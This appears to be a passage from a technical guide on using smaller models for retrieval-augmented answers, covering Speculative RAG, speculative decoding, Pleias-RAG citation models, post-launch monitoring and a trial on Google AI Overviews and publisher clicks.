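*Speculative RAG*, a 2024 method from researchers at Google and elsewhere, divides the work between two models. Software groups the retrieved documents by content, then builds several small sets, each with documents from different groups. A small model trained for the task writes a draft and a short justification from each set at the same time. A larger model then scores the drafts and picks one. On PubHealth, a test of health claims, compared with ordinary retrieval using the larger model, the method raised accuracy by about 13 points and roughly halved the delay.

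The larger model saves time by reading the drafts and their justifications instead of the documents, so it cannot detect a warning that every draft misses. It can also choose only one draft, even if two drafts each contain half the answer.

*Speculative decoding* speeds up the large model without changing its answers, so it solves a different problem despite the similar name. The small model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass. For example, if the next word is either "kills" or "spares", the large model might give them probabilities of 90% and 10%, while the small model gives them 60% and 40%.

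1. The small model proposes "kills" 60% of the time. The large model considers that word even more likely, so the software always accepts it.
2. The small model proposes "spares" 40% of the time. The software accepts it with a probability of 10/40, which makes "spares" the final word 10% of the time.
3. In the other 30% of cases the software rejects "spares" and chooses from the words that the small model had underrated. Here that is only "kills", which brings its total to 90%.

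The output follows exactly the large model's probabilities. Generally, a token proposed by the small model is always accepted if the large model gives it a higher probability than the small model does. Otherwise, it is accepted with probability p/q, where p is the large model's probability for the token and q is the small model's. Early tests on an 11-billion-parameter model ran two to three times faster.

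A team using this method doesn't need a quality margin, because the answers are as good as the large model's and contain the same kinds of mistakes. The savings are smaller than when a small model writes the answers, since the large model still processes every token. If the small model guesses badly, or if the chip is already busy serving many users, the gain can disappear.

### Training a small model to cite

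A team can also train a small model specifically to write from sources. The French company Pleias did this with Pleias-RAG, two models with about 350 million and 1 billion parameters. It trained them on artificial examples of questions with retrieved sources, and the models quote the sources word for word to support their statements. Pleias reported that they were competitive with general-purpose models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia pages.

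Ordinary software can easily check that quoted words appear in the source, but not that they support the statement. For example, a model could quote "do not apply" correctly from a label but say it refers to the wrong grass. A specialised model may do worse on material unlike its training examples, such as live scores or long tables, so it needs the same tests as any other candidate.

### Checks after launch

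A model that passed its test can later give worse answers even if the model stays the same, because the web, the search system and people's queries change. The team should therefore keep a fixed set of queries with saved evidence, and run it whenever the model, its instructions or the checker changes. It should also grade answers to a fresh sample of real queries every week or month, to look for problems that the fixed set doesn't contain.

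The team should report results separately for each type of query in both sets. It should also track how often each type gets an answer, since a feature can appear to improve by showing fewer answers to hard questions. Xu and colleagues found that Google showed overviews much less often on politically sensitive topics, a difference that an average over all queries would hide. Tracking many types produces false alarms. With 20 types and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the team should expect about one per round, so it should repeat the test before acting on a single bad result.

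Before showing users the small model's answers, the team can run the model in the background on real queries and grade its answers against the current model's. If the results are good, the team can run a randomised trial in which some users get the small model and others keep the frontier model, with the same search system behind both. Useful measures include how often people rephrase their query, open a source or report an error. If 20% of searches lead to a rephrased query and the team wants to rule out a rise of half a percentage point, it needs about 79,000 searches in each group, or more if it accounts for users making several searches each.

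In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran a trial to test whether overviews matter at all, but didn't compare the models that write them. In January and February 2026, 1,065 people in the United States installed a browser extension for two weeks. It left Google unchanged for 396 people, hid AI Overviews for 374, and sent the other 295 to AI Mode. More than 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change to the page or weren't sure.

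About 42% of searches would have shown an overview. On those searches, people made an average of 0.61 clicks per search on ordinary results when the extension hid the overview and 0.38 when it didn't, a fall of 38%. The share of these searches with no click on an ordinary result rose from 54% to 72%. The two groups behaved almost identically on searches that wouldn't have shown an overview anyway, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. In a later summary with revised figures, Agarwal and Sen put the fall in clicks at 39.8% and report that people who clicked spent about the same time on the sites in both groups.

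In a survey at the end, the two groups gave almost the same ratings for satisfaction, the quality of information and the ease of finding it. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews take visitors from websites without measurably improving the user's experience. The AI Mode group was less satisfied, but many of its members dropped out or found ways around the extension, so that comparison is less reliable.

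If removing the overviews altogether didn't change the satisfaction people reported in the survey, a similar survey is unlikely to detect a switch from a frontier model to a small one. Clicks are more sensitive but harder to interpret, because a person may skip the sources when the answer is good or when it is wrong but sounds convincing. A team choosing between the models therefore has to grade a sample of the answers that each group received.
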